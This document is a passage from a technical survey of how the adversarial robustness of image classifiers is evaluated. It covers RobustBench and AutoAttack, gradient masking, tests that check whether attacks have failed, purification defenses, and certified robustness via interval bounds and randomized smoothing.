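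A model can satisfy all the entry rules and still mask its gradients. k-Winners-Take-All, for example, is deterministic and has nonzero gradients. Croce and Hein list its claimed accuracy as 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, caused more than 10 points of that drop after the gradient attacks had finished.

The checklist by Carlini and colleagues lists such a result as a sign that the gradient attacks are failing. Croce and colleagues followed up by running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The leaderboard marks such entries as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers try further attacks on them. In 2021 k-Winners-Take-All was the only marked entry.

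The hand-designed attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to almost zero, partly because it used more computation. It used two million queries per image, compared with at most 150,000 for thirty runs of Square Attack.

The two teams also tested some other defenses in common. In the table, k-Winners-Take-All is the version with adversarial training.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Hand-designed attack |
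|---|---|---|
| Rethinking cross-entropy | 0.0% | Under 0.5% |
| ME-Net | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.5% | 0.16% |

The two teams may have attacked different trained copies of ME-Net and scored its random outputs differently, so the gaps of a few points in those rows mean little. AutoAttack came close to the hand-designed attacks in three of the four rows, and in the fourth its results would have triggered the warning. This supports combining a fixed test with a warning. But some of the thirteen defenses are detectors, which AutoAttack can't run on directly, and the comparison leaves them out.

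The flag compares attacks only with each other, so it isn't raised when Square Attack fails along with the rest. It may also flag sound models. On eight of the nine MNIST models in Croce and Hein's main table, including the network by Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack alone lowered accuracy more than any of the gradient attacks. The difference was usually a few points, enough to raise the flag even though the models are clearly robust. A flagged score therefore needs more testing, but the flag alone doesn't show that the defense is broken.

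### The leaderboard in 2026

The highest CIFAR-10 score at a budget of 8/255 was 59.5% in the 2020 rerun, achieved by the model by Carmon and colleagues. It rose to 66.6% in 2021 and 73.7% by April 2026.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analyzed all 186 models that RobustBench listed for small pixel changes. The most accurate model under AutoAttack in each of the four categories came from Amini and colleagues, who in 2024 published MeanSparse, a method that simplifies a network's internal values after training. The last column shows how much clean accuracy models in each category lose on average compared with an ordinary network of exactly the same design, with the number of models compared in brackets.

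| Category | Clean accuracy, top model | AutoAttack, top model | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 7.9 points (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 points (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 points (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points (30) |

Bunzel calls the CIFAR-10 model in the first row the most robust, based on AutoAttack scores. RobustBench ranked it second in April 2026 because a stronger attack had lowered its accuracy below that of the leading model.

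The higher scores come partly from more data and larger networks, as well as from better training methods. The leading models still use variants of adversarial training. Croce and colleagues mark entries that use extra data because it gives "a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy". In the 2020 rerun, the two best CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 used additional images and scored 59.5% and 56.0%, while a model by Rice and colleagues scored 53.4% without them. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues had two of the top three entries. One used extra data and scored 66.56%. The other used synthetic images instead and scored 64.58%, but with a deeper network.

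These comparisons suggest that extra data adds between two and six points. This estimate is rough because the models also differ in their networks and training methods. For the same reason, the comparisons can't isolate the effect of network size. A new entry may therefore rank first because of a larger training run rather than the method it proposes.

### What later attack ensembles found

If AutoAttack regularly missed adversarial examples on the leading models, a different set of attacks should lower their scores. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) tested this in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* with AutoAE, a program that builds an attack ensemble automatically. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble. At each stage it tries every attack from a pool of known attacks at several step counts, and adds the one that breaks the most additional images per step.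 As a hypothetical example, one attack might break 30 more images in 100 steps and another 40 more in 200 steps. AutoAE would add the first, because it breaks 0.3 images per step and the other only 0.2.

Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting ensemble breaks at least 63% as many images as the best possible ensemble of the same total length. The comparison covers only ensembles built from the same pool of attacks, and the guarantee holds only for the model and images used to build the ensemble.

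They built one ensemble for ℓ∞ changes and one for ℓ2 changes, each on a single older model. In January 2022, the models ranked 49th and 14th on their respective leaderboards. They then ran the ensembles unchanged on 45 of RobustBench's top models and got below the lowest known score on 29 of them.

The ensemble lowered the score by less than 0.1 percentage points on 22 of the 29 models, and the typical drop was 0.04 points, or four images in 10,000. The top CIFAR-10 model went from 66.56% to 66.53%. Only two scores fell by more than a point. An ImageNet model went from 26.24% to 24.80%, and an ℓ2 model by Rice and colleagues went from 67.68% to 64.40%. The ensemble lowered only three of the other 14 scores in the ℓ2 category, none by more than 0.04 points.

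AutoAttack's scores for these models were hard to improve on with attacks of the same type. Croce and colleagues had noticed the same on the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, where the best and second-best attacks on record differed by 0.03 points. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the attacks were more varied. AutoAE's pool included three of AutoAttack's four components, and all the attacks in it follow gradients, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples.

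Liu and colleagues also report one result that doesn't fit this picture. A new ensemble they built specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model reduced its accuracy to 46.3%, 20 points below the earlier result. They take this as a sign that AutoAE works even better when it can train on a stronger defense. But the ensemble consists of four familiar attacks totaling 664 steps, and AutoAttack, which includes versions of two of them, had left accuracy above 66%. Such a large drop from ordinary attacks needs an independent check before anyone treats the model as broken.

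### The cost in clean accuracy

Developers usually report a robust model's clean accuracy but not what the same network would achieve with ordinary training, so Bunzel compared the two. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models lost an average of 7.9 points of clean accuracy, almost exactly the loss Mądry and colleagues reported for their own network in 2017. The loss was smaller for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 changes and much larger on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

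The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the average robust model. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 have an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98 models in the category. These ten still misclassify about one unaltered image in 16, while the best ordinary classifier, with 99.5% accuracy, misclassifies one in 200. On ImageNet, the top robust model's clean accuracy is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary model.

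The averages in the table cover only the 90 models for which Bunzel found an exact match. For another 94, Bunzel substituted a similar network, which makes the comparison less certain. On CIFAR-100, some of the accuracies used for the substitutes appear to be wrong. The top model's stated loss of 20.2 points implies that the ordinary network has 95.34% accuracy, but that is the substitute's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. Bunzel's CIFAR-100 average that includes the substitutes, a loss of 17.5 points, is therefore probably too high. Even for the exact matches, the comparison is imperfect because the ordinary accuracies come from papers and software libraries that used different training procedures.

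Whether the loss of accuracy on unaltered images is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. Compared with a hypothetical ordinary network that classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones, the top CIFAR-10 model in the table loses 5.9 points on unaltered images and gains 75.3 points on attacked ones. It therefore makes fewer errors overall once more than about 7% of the images are attacks. This calculation counts all errors equally, so an organization that loses far more from a successful attack than from an ordinary mistake would prefer the robust model at a much lower rate of attack.

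### Disputes over the benchmark

A public leaderboard with one known test gives developers a reason to tune their defenses to that test. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this risk and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. They have also promised to replace AutoAttack if another standard test consistently does better with a similar amount of computation. The MeanSparse case shows that the extra column can work, since a stronger attack lowered a leading score by more than two points and changed the order at the top. But the column depends on someone choosing to run such attacks, and the same weakness left RobustML incomplete. Matching figures in an entry's two columns could therefore mean either that many serious attacks failed to lower the score or that nobody tried one.

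Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) argue in *ROBIC* that tests on MNIST and CIFAR images do not reflect the difficulty of real image classification, and their RoBIC benchmark uses photographs of at least 224 × 224 pixels. They also point out that many attacks produce pixel values that no image file can store. A real attacker has to round these values to whole numbers, which can undo a very small change.

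Their main complaint is that a score at one fixed budget depends on an arbitrary choice. They found that accuracy under attack falls roughly exponentially as the allowed distortion D grows:

accuracy(D) ≈ accuracy(0) · 2^(−D/H)

Here D is the typical change per pixel value, measured in levels from 0 to 255, and H is the half-distortion, the change that cuts a model's accuracy in half. Suppose model A has 80% clean accuracy and a half-distortion of 1 level, while model B has 60% and 2 levels (invented numbers). A leads 57% to 50% in accuracy at a distortion of 0.5, but B leads 30% to 20% at a distortion of 2. A leaderboard with a single budget would show only one of these results, while RoBIC reports clean accuracy and half-distortion separately.

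In their tests, an ordinary ResNet-50, a common photograph classifier, had 77.9% clean accuracy and a half-distortion of 0.10 levels under white-box attack. An adversarially trained version had 60.8% and 2.56 levels. By the formula, a change of one level would leave the ordinary network with less than 0.1% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with about 46%.

The objection about image size applies less to RobustBench than it used to. RobustBench had six ImageNet models in 2021 and 30 by 2026, although more than half of its entries for small pixel changes still classify CIFAR-10 images. Croce and colleagues reply to the objection about budgets that they use values established in the literature, chosen so that the correct label should stay the same. This makes scores comparable across papers, but it doesn't answer the objection that a different budget could reverse a ranking. RoBIC has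 a similar tuning problem because it relies on one white-box and one black-box attack, both known in advance.

A broader objection is that attackers need not limit themselves to small pixel changes. Croce and colleagues agree that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. They found that models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tend to be more accurate on images from other sources and on images with common faults such as noise or blur, so the scores are somewhat informative beyond their threat model. They also found weaknesses that the ranking does not show. Robust accuracy varies widely between classes and is especially low for deer under ℓ∞ attacks. Most of the robust models they tested were also worse than ordinary ones at detecting images that belong to none of the classes they were trained on.

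The exclusion of some models is the hardest problem to fix. Croce and colleagues admit that the entry rules may bias the leaderboard, and that randomness can help make a model robust. They chose to include only defenses they could score reliably, and they intend to relax the rules once reliable standard tests exist for the other kinds. RoBIC has similar limits, because its attacks also need a usable gradient and a deterministic model. A defense's absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence against it, and developers of excluded defenses have to rely on adaptive attacks instead.

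RobustBench's maintainers wrote in 2021 that a leaderboard is useful only if it reflects the latest advances. Bunzel found in 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboard is outdated by that standard.

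## Experiments that check whether an attack has failed

High accuracy under attack can mean that the defense is strong or that the attack is weak. RobustBench's warning flag doesn't distinguish these cases when every attack fails. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing the attack on a problem with a known answer.

They compare a robustness claim to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding an error in one line, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, an outsider can invalidate the evidence for a defense by showing that the attack used to test it was too weak, without breaking the defense.

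### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and then check whether the developers' attack finds it. For a CIFAR-10 image and a perturbation budget of 8 levels, their "binarization test" works as follows:

1. Draw 999 random images from inside the allowed region around the original. Draw one more from a corner of that region, where every pixel value has moved up or down by the full 8 levels.
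2. Run all these images and the original through the defended network, stopping before the last layer, and record the internal values.
3. Train a new last layer to label the corner image "1" and all the others "0". If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the developers' attack on the new model, starting from the original image. It succeeds if it finds any allowed image with the label "1".
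5. Try about as many random images as the attack tried, and record whether any of them has the label "1".

The corner image is within the budget and has a different label from the original, so an attack that finds no adversarial example has missed at least one. The new model keeps every layer except the last, so anything in the earlier layers that hindered the attack still does. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits match the original range, because very large logits can stop an attack by themselves.

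The full test repeats this for 512 images and requires the attack to succeed on at least 95% of them. Step 5 shows how hard the test is. An attack that scores 97% is finding examples that are hard to find if random guessing scores only 5%, but if random guessing scores 90%, the test was too easy for the 97% to mean much.

An evaluator can make the test harder by adding more images labeled "0", or by moving the dividing line between the labels closer to the corner image. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. They ran the test on the defense by Mustafa and colleagues with three attacks, which had reduced its accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks found fewer planted examples, while the strongest still found them all.

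A defense with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted example. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything in this new problem. The inverted version requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions.

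### Results for thirteen defenses

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defenses, and the attacks used in the original evaluations failed it for eleven of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues then looked for the fault in the evaluations of the other two.

The original attack on a defense by Sarkar and colleagues found only 4% of the planted examples. The code had not frozen the network's normalization layers, so the model's behavior changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze these layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found every planted example, and the defense's accuracy fell from the claimed 60.15% to 1% or less.

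The other defense was a detector by Yang and colleagues, who had evaluated it with an attack that ignored the detector. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that fools the classifier while matching the internal values of an ordinary image. Their attack scored 99% and reduced the defense's accuracy from the claimed 99% to below 12%.

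A stronger attack was by then available for each of the thirteen defenses, and nine of these attacks passed the test. The other four had broken their defenses but still failed the test, though they did better on it than the original attacks. Two of the four were standard attacks from AutoAttack's collection that nobody had adapted to the defense. An attack that fails the test can therefore still break a weak defense, but if it doesn't break a defense, that is poor evidence that the defense is robust.

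### What passing the test proves

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. One was the original evaluation of EMPIR, the vote among three networks. Its attack moved images away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so when the model had misclassified an unaltered image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The binarization test could not expose this flaw because the model it uses labels every original image correctly.

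The other was the evaluation by Zhang and Wang. Random guessing found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, even when Zimmermann and colleagues used 9,999 inner images instead of 999. The test was so easy that it could not distinguish a weak attack from a strong one.

Passing the test shows that the attack can find adversarial examples planted in an altered model, but those in the original model may be harder to find. The altered model separates only two groups of images instead of ten classes. Replacing the last layer can also remove an obstacle that the attack would face on the real defense. The evaluator sets the test's difficulty and could keep lowering it until a weak attack passes, which only the comparison with random guessing would reveal.

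Zimmermann and colleagues therefore call passing the test a necessary condition for a good evaluation. They expect developers of unusual defenses to write their own versions of it, because some classifiers, such as those that compare images with stored examples, have no linear last layer to replace.

### Six warning signs

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six signs that something is wrong with the attack itself and gives a fix for each.

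| Warning sign | What raises it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Use EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
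| Incomplete optimization | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a substitute model but not the defense | Include every part of the defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no perturbation budget | Change the loss function |

Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe silent success, in which an attack finds an image that fools the model but returns one that doesn't. PGD can step into a region where the model is wrong and then out again, and the PGD code in four widely used software libraries returned only the last image.

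They ran these checks on seven defenses whose published evaluations other researchers had already shown to be wrong. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images, at a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR models and 0.5 for MNIST models.

| Defense | Signs raised by the original attack | Original attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
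| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one check only) | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
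| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

Two models with sound evaluations, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, showed no signs of a failed attack. For k-Winners-Take-All, two signs remained after the repair, which suggested that a better attack could reduce accuracy below 9%. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand had already reduced it to almost zero.

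The signs are less informative about the strongest defenses. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of APGD on six more models, five of them listed on RobustBench. On those five, the attack without a budget failed on two to five of every ten images, and they concluded that the evaluations were unreliable. But Liu and colleagues' new attack ensembles later barely changed most of RobustBench's top scores. One possible explanation is that an attack without a budget gets stuck far from the original image, in places that an attack limited to 8 levels never reaches.

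The signs take little computation and suggest what to fix, but they apply only to attacks that follow gradients. The binarization test works with any kind of attack, although it doesn't identify the fault. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can remove known errors but can't show that a program has none.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented a defense that seemed to match adversarial training without using it. The defense makes four copies of the image at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 and adds random noise, shifts and color changes. The network classifies all the copies at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that after an attack on the last layer, the correct class can often still be recovered from earlier layers, so they trained a small classifier on each layer and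 combined the outputs.

CrossMax combines the layers' outputs in a way that limits the influence of any one layer. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across layers from that class's scores, and takes a middle or near-top value for each class. In this invented example, an attacker has made the third layer classify a cat as a dog.

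| | Cat | Dog | Cat, after subtraction | Dog, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 30 | −28 | 0 |
| Combined | 3.7 (average) | 11.3 (average) | 0 (median) | −2 (median) |

A plain average gives "dog", while CrossMax gives "cat". In CrossMax, the median for each class comes from a single layer, and a different layer may supply it after the attacker's next step. Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered this an advantage, but it also means that the gradient can poorly predict what happens after that step, much as in k-Winners-Take-All.

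Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack for randomized defenses. The best leaderboard scores at the time were 73.71% and 42.67%. With some adversarial training, the defense reached 78.13% and 51.28%. They also showed that attacks on their models produced changes that people could recognize as the target class, which they took as further evidence of robustness.

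There were reasons for caution. The CIFAR-10 figures came from 128 images, so chance alone could typically move them by about four points. The headline figures were also higher than the accuracy listed for the separate attacks. On CIFAR-100, the headline figure was 48.16%, while the figures for the two APGD attacks were 40.63% and 37.32%. Combining attacks can't raise the accuracy of a deterministic model, but a randomized model may classify some of the finished adversarial examples correctly when it runs on them again.

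Zhang and colleagues found stronger evidence of gradient masking in a study first published as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). Ordinary PGD lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did, and a planted-failure test had a pass rate of only about 60%. Their adaptive attack, which replaced CrossMax with a plain average, left 11.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.9% to about 14%.

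These results are corrected, because the first version of the attack exceeded the perturbation budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) found that the attack's 20 rounds could change a pixel value by up to 160 levels. The binarization test and the six warning signs are designed to detect attacks that are too weak, not attacks that exceed the budget. An evaluator can catch this mistake by measuring the final image's distance from the original.

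Fort also ran his own attack, within the budget, on a larger version of the defense than Zhang and colleagues had tested. In his preliminary result, the larger version kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This suggests that it has some robustness, but the figure is well below the original claim.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed an attacked image of a house that the model labeled "road" and one of the sea that it labeled "mountain". Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed with the model. If this is common, some of the model's apparent errors are reasonable answers. But two images and a short list of answers can't show how common it is, and other models are tested under the same attack budget.

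### Defenses that optimize at test time

RobustBench excludes models that solve an optimization problem for each image before classifying it. Some of these defenses adjust the image to remove an attacker's changes, while others adjust the network. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine such defenses with attacks chosen for each one. It also attacked the underlying network without the defense, to see how much robustness the optimization added. All tests used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, except that the budget was 2/255 for the defense by Chen and colleagues.

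| Developers | Claimed | New attack | Network without the defense | Time to classify an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Chen and colleagues | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
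| Hwang and colleagues | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All nine defenses were less robust than claimed. Four made a robust network slightly worse, and one made no difference. The defense by Yoon and colleagues, which cleans images with a generative model, helped the most, raising accuracy from 0.0% to 33.7%. Adversarial training achieves more without slowing the classifier down.

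A strong attack can give a misleading result, as it did in the evaluation by Kang and colleagues. They ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and passed the resulting images to their defense. AutoAttack returns the original image when it can't fool a network, and the underlying network was already robust, so most of the images that reached the defense were unchanged. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy with this method. When they instead used APGD to alter every image as harmfully as possible for the underlying network, the defense's accuracy fell to 52.2%.

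*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) retested three of these methods and likewise found no significant improvement in worst-case accuracy. The paper proposes another test-time defense, which switches off selected neurons, and reports consistent gains from it.

### Purification by diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing random noise in many small steps. DiffPure, a defense by Nie and colleagues, adds noise to an image to obscure the attacker's changes, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack fails on such defenses: gradients vanish or explode over the many steps, computing them takes a lot of memory, and the process is highly random.

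BPDA avoids most of the computation by treating the cleaning step as if it returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found this reasonable for blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image little. Diffusion models make larger, structured changes even to unaltered images, so BPDA is much less effective against them.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommends PGD with EOT, which succeeded more often than AutoAttack. An attacker can save computation by calculating the gradient through a version of the purification process with fewer, longer steps. *ADBM* (2024) considers the earlier tests of DiffPure still insufficient. Its attack computes the full gradient by storing only part of the calculation and recomputing the rest. It uses enough steps and random samples that adding more doesn't help.

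*Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks on a diffusion purifier. The first trained a substitute network to imitate the purifier and used about 2,000 GPU-hours. The second computed gradients through the whole defense and needed two GPUs for two days. On 64 images that were classified correctly before the attack, it reduced the estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1% (nine images) after 100 steps. The purifier's randomness can cause mistakes by itself, so it may account for some of these errors.

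*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers that clean screenshots for AI agents and checks whether its own attack is strong enough. Continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a run of APGD lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15 points. The 15-point drop was measured on only 20 web pages, with a margin of error from 2.5 to 30 points, but it suggests the original attack stopped too early on that purifier. At a budget of 128/255, enough to turn a whole screenshot gray, the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy. Unless an agent could guess correctly about that often, the attack may still be too weak.

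Other recent evaluations leave larger gaps. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a processing step that blocks gradients from reaching the attacker, and counts the resulting rise in accuracy as robustness. This is gradient masking, and the similar results it reports under adaptive and standard attacks may only mean that the adaptive attack wasn't working. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA with EOT because full gradients are too computationally demanding, and leaves one competing purifier out of the adaptive test for the same reason. If BPDA is as weak against audio purifiers as against image purifiers, the reported robustness is too high. *NADD* (2026) uses the shortened process and averages over 20 random samples, which is closer to the recommended method.

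Some newer purifiers repeatedly adjust the image to make it more natural according to a diffusion model. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) combines the model's outputs at several noise levels to decide each adjustment. An attacker must calculate how a change to the original image affects every later adjustment. If the attack software treats the adjustments as fixed, the gradient omits this effect and the measured robustness can be severely inflated. *TARO* therefore keeps the whole calculation available to the attacker. Wesego and Rooshenas report higher accuracy than earlier purifiers, particularly against ℓ∞ changes.

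They also report that DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis and colleagues, reduced the accuracy of one version of DiffPure to 0.0%. DiffBreak makes smooth changes that are hard for people to notice, instead of keeping the change to every pixel within a fixed budget. The result therefore shows a weakness outside the usual threat model and gives little information about DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255.

Developers who lack a convincing adaptive attack can make a narrower robustness claim. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests a defense for networks that keep adjusting to new images. The paper tries attacks that target the defense directly, but claims robustness only against black-box attackers who build adversarial examples on another model. It describes the fully adaptive attacker as an open challenge.

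## What mathematical proofs of robustness add

Unlike a failed attack, a mathematical proof can show that no change to an image within the perturbation budget, tried or untried, will alter the model's prediction. A model's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and on which it has been proved robust in this way. It is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy.

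### Why exact robust accuracy is out of reach

Each neuron in a ReLU network is either active or set to zero. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network is a linear function of the image, and finding the most harmful change is easy. But changing the image can switch neurons on or off. If 50 neurons can switch, there are up to 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations to check.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can check a proposed example by running the network on it, but finding one or ruling one out is hard in general. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and some networks are much easier to check than others.

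A verifier is a program that looks for proofs of robustness. A complete verifier eventually determines whether each image is robust, but the time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier uses a simpler calculation that can fail to prove an image robust even when it is. Modern verifiers start with the simpler calculation and split the unresolved cases into smaller ones.

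### Passing intervals through the layers

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe one of the simplest of these calculations, interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values that each pixel may take and works out the range of every neuron, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, its outputs have:

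c′ = Wc + b

r′ = |W| r

W holds the layer's weights, b holds its constants, and |W| is W with all minus signs removed. ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. At the last layer, the verifier checks whether the lowest possible logit of the correct class exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class. If it does, no allowed change to the input can alter the predicted label.

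In an invented example, a network takes a single pixel value x, which is 0.5 in the original image. Its cat logit is 3x and its dog logit is 2x + 0.1, so the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by exactly x − 0.1.

| Budget | Cat logit | Dog logit | Lowest lead from intervals | True lowest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.35 to 1.65 | 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 1.20 to 1.80 | 0.90 to 1.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

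The intervals prove that the label is safe at a budget of 0.05. They fail to prove it at 0.10, although the label is safe there too, because the calculation combines the lowest cat logit, which needs x = 0.4, with the highest dog logit, which needs x = 0.6, and no single image produces both. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the method proves very little about an ordinary deep network.

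Developers therefore train networks to keep these ranges narrow. Training with more precise bounds usually gives worse results, possibly because they make the loss harder to minimize. The best recent methods combine intervals with adversarial training. Their training loss is not a strict upper bound on the worst case, but the final certificates are still sound because a separate verifier computes them after training.

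### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the ℓ2 distance within which this label cannot change:

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that a noisy copy gets the most common label and the second most common one. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so:

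r = 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

An attacker who changes the image also shifts all of its noisy copies by the same amount. A shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise. At worst, it moves the top label's position from 1.28 to 0 and its rival's from −1.28 to 0, which gives both labels a probability of 50%. After any smaller change, the original label is still more likely.

Because p₁ and p₂ aren't known exactly, the evaluator estimates them from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit for p₁ and upper limit for p₂. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same label, p₁ is at least 0.933 at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is about 1.9. Certifying a larger radius takes more computation. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test on 10,000 images could include about ten false certificates.

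The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, which takes the vote. The original network may still fail when an input changes slightly, so an organization that certifies the smoothed model but runs the original network to save time has no guarantee for the network it runs.

### Enclosing the true value

The MNIST network that kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, just above its proven 93.32%, shows how closely an attack and a proof can enclose the true value. Huan Zhang and colleagues had trained it for provable robustness in 2020 and reported 96.38% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.3. The results from Croce and Hein divide the 10,000 test images as follows:

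| Status | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 162 |
| Broken by AutoAttack | 442 |
| Neither broken nor proven robust | 64 |
| Proven robust | 9,332 |

Only the 64 images in the third row, or 0.64 points, remain unsettled. With the proof alone, the gap between the proven and reported scores would have been about three points, and AutoAttack closed most of it. This network also had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack of the nine MNIST models Croce and Hein tested, so training for provable robustness did not make it a weaker defense.

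Melis and colleagues got a similar result in 2026, with accuracy of 94.64% under AutoAttack and proven accuracy of 93.98% at the same budget. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and the two bounds are rarely both this high on color photographs.

### The gap between certified and empirical scores

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the top RobustBench model of April 2026 had 73.71% accuracy under attack. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet has the best certified accuracy at 40.39%, about 33 percentage points lower. SortNet is a network with a built-in limit on how fast its outputs can change. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes networks of this kind as the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this budget.

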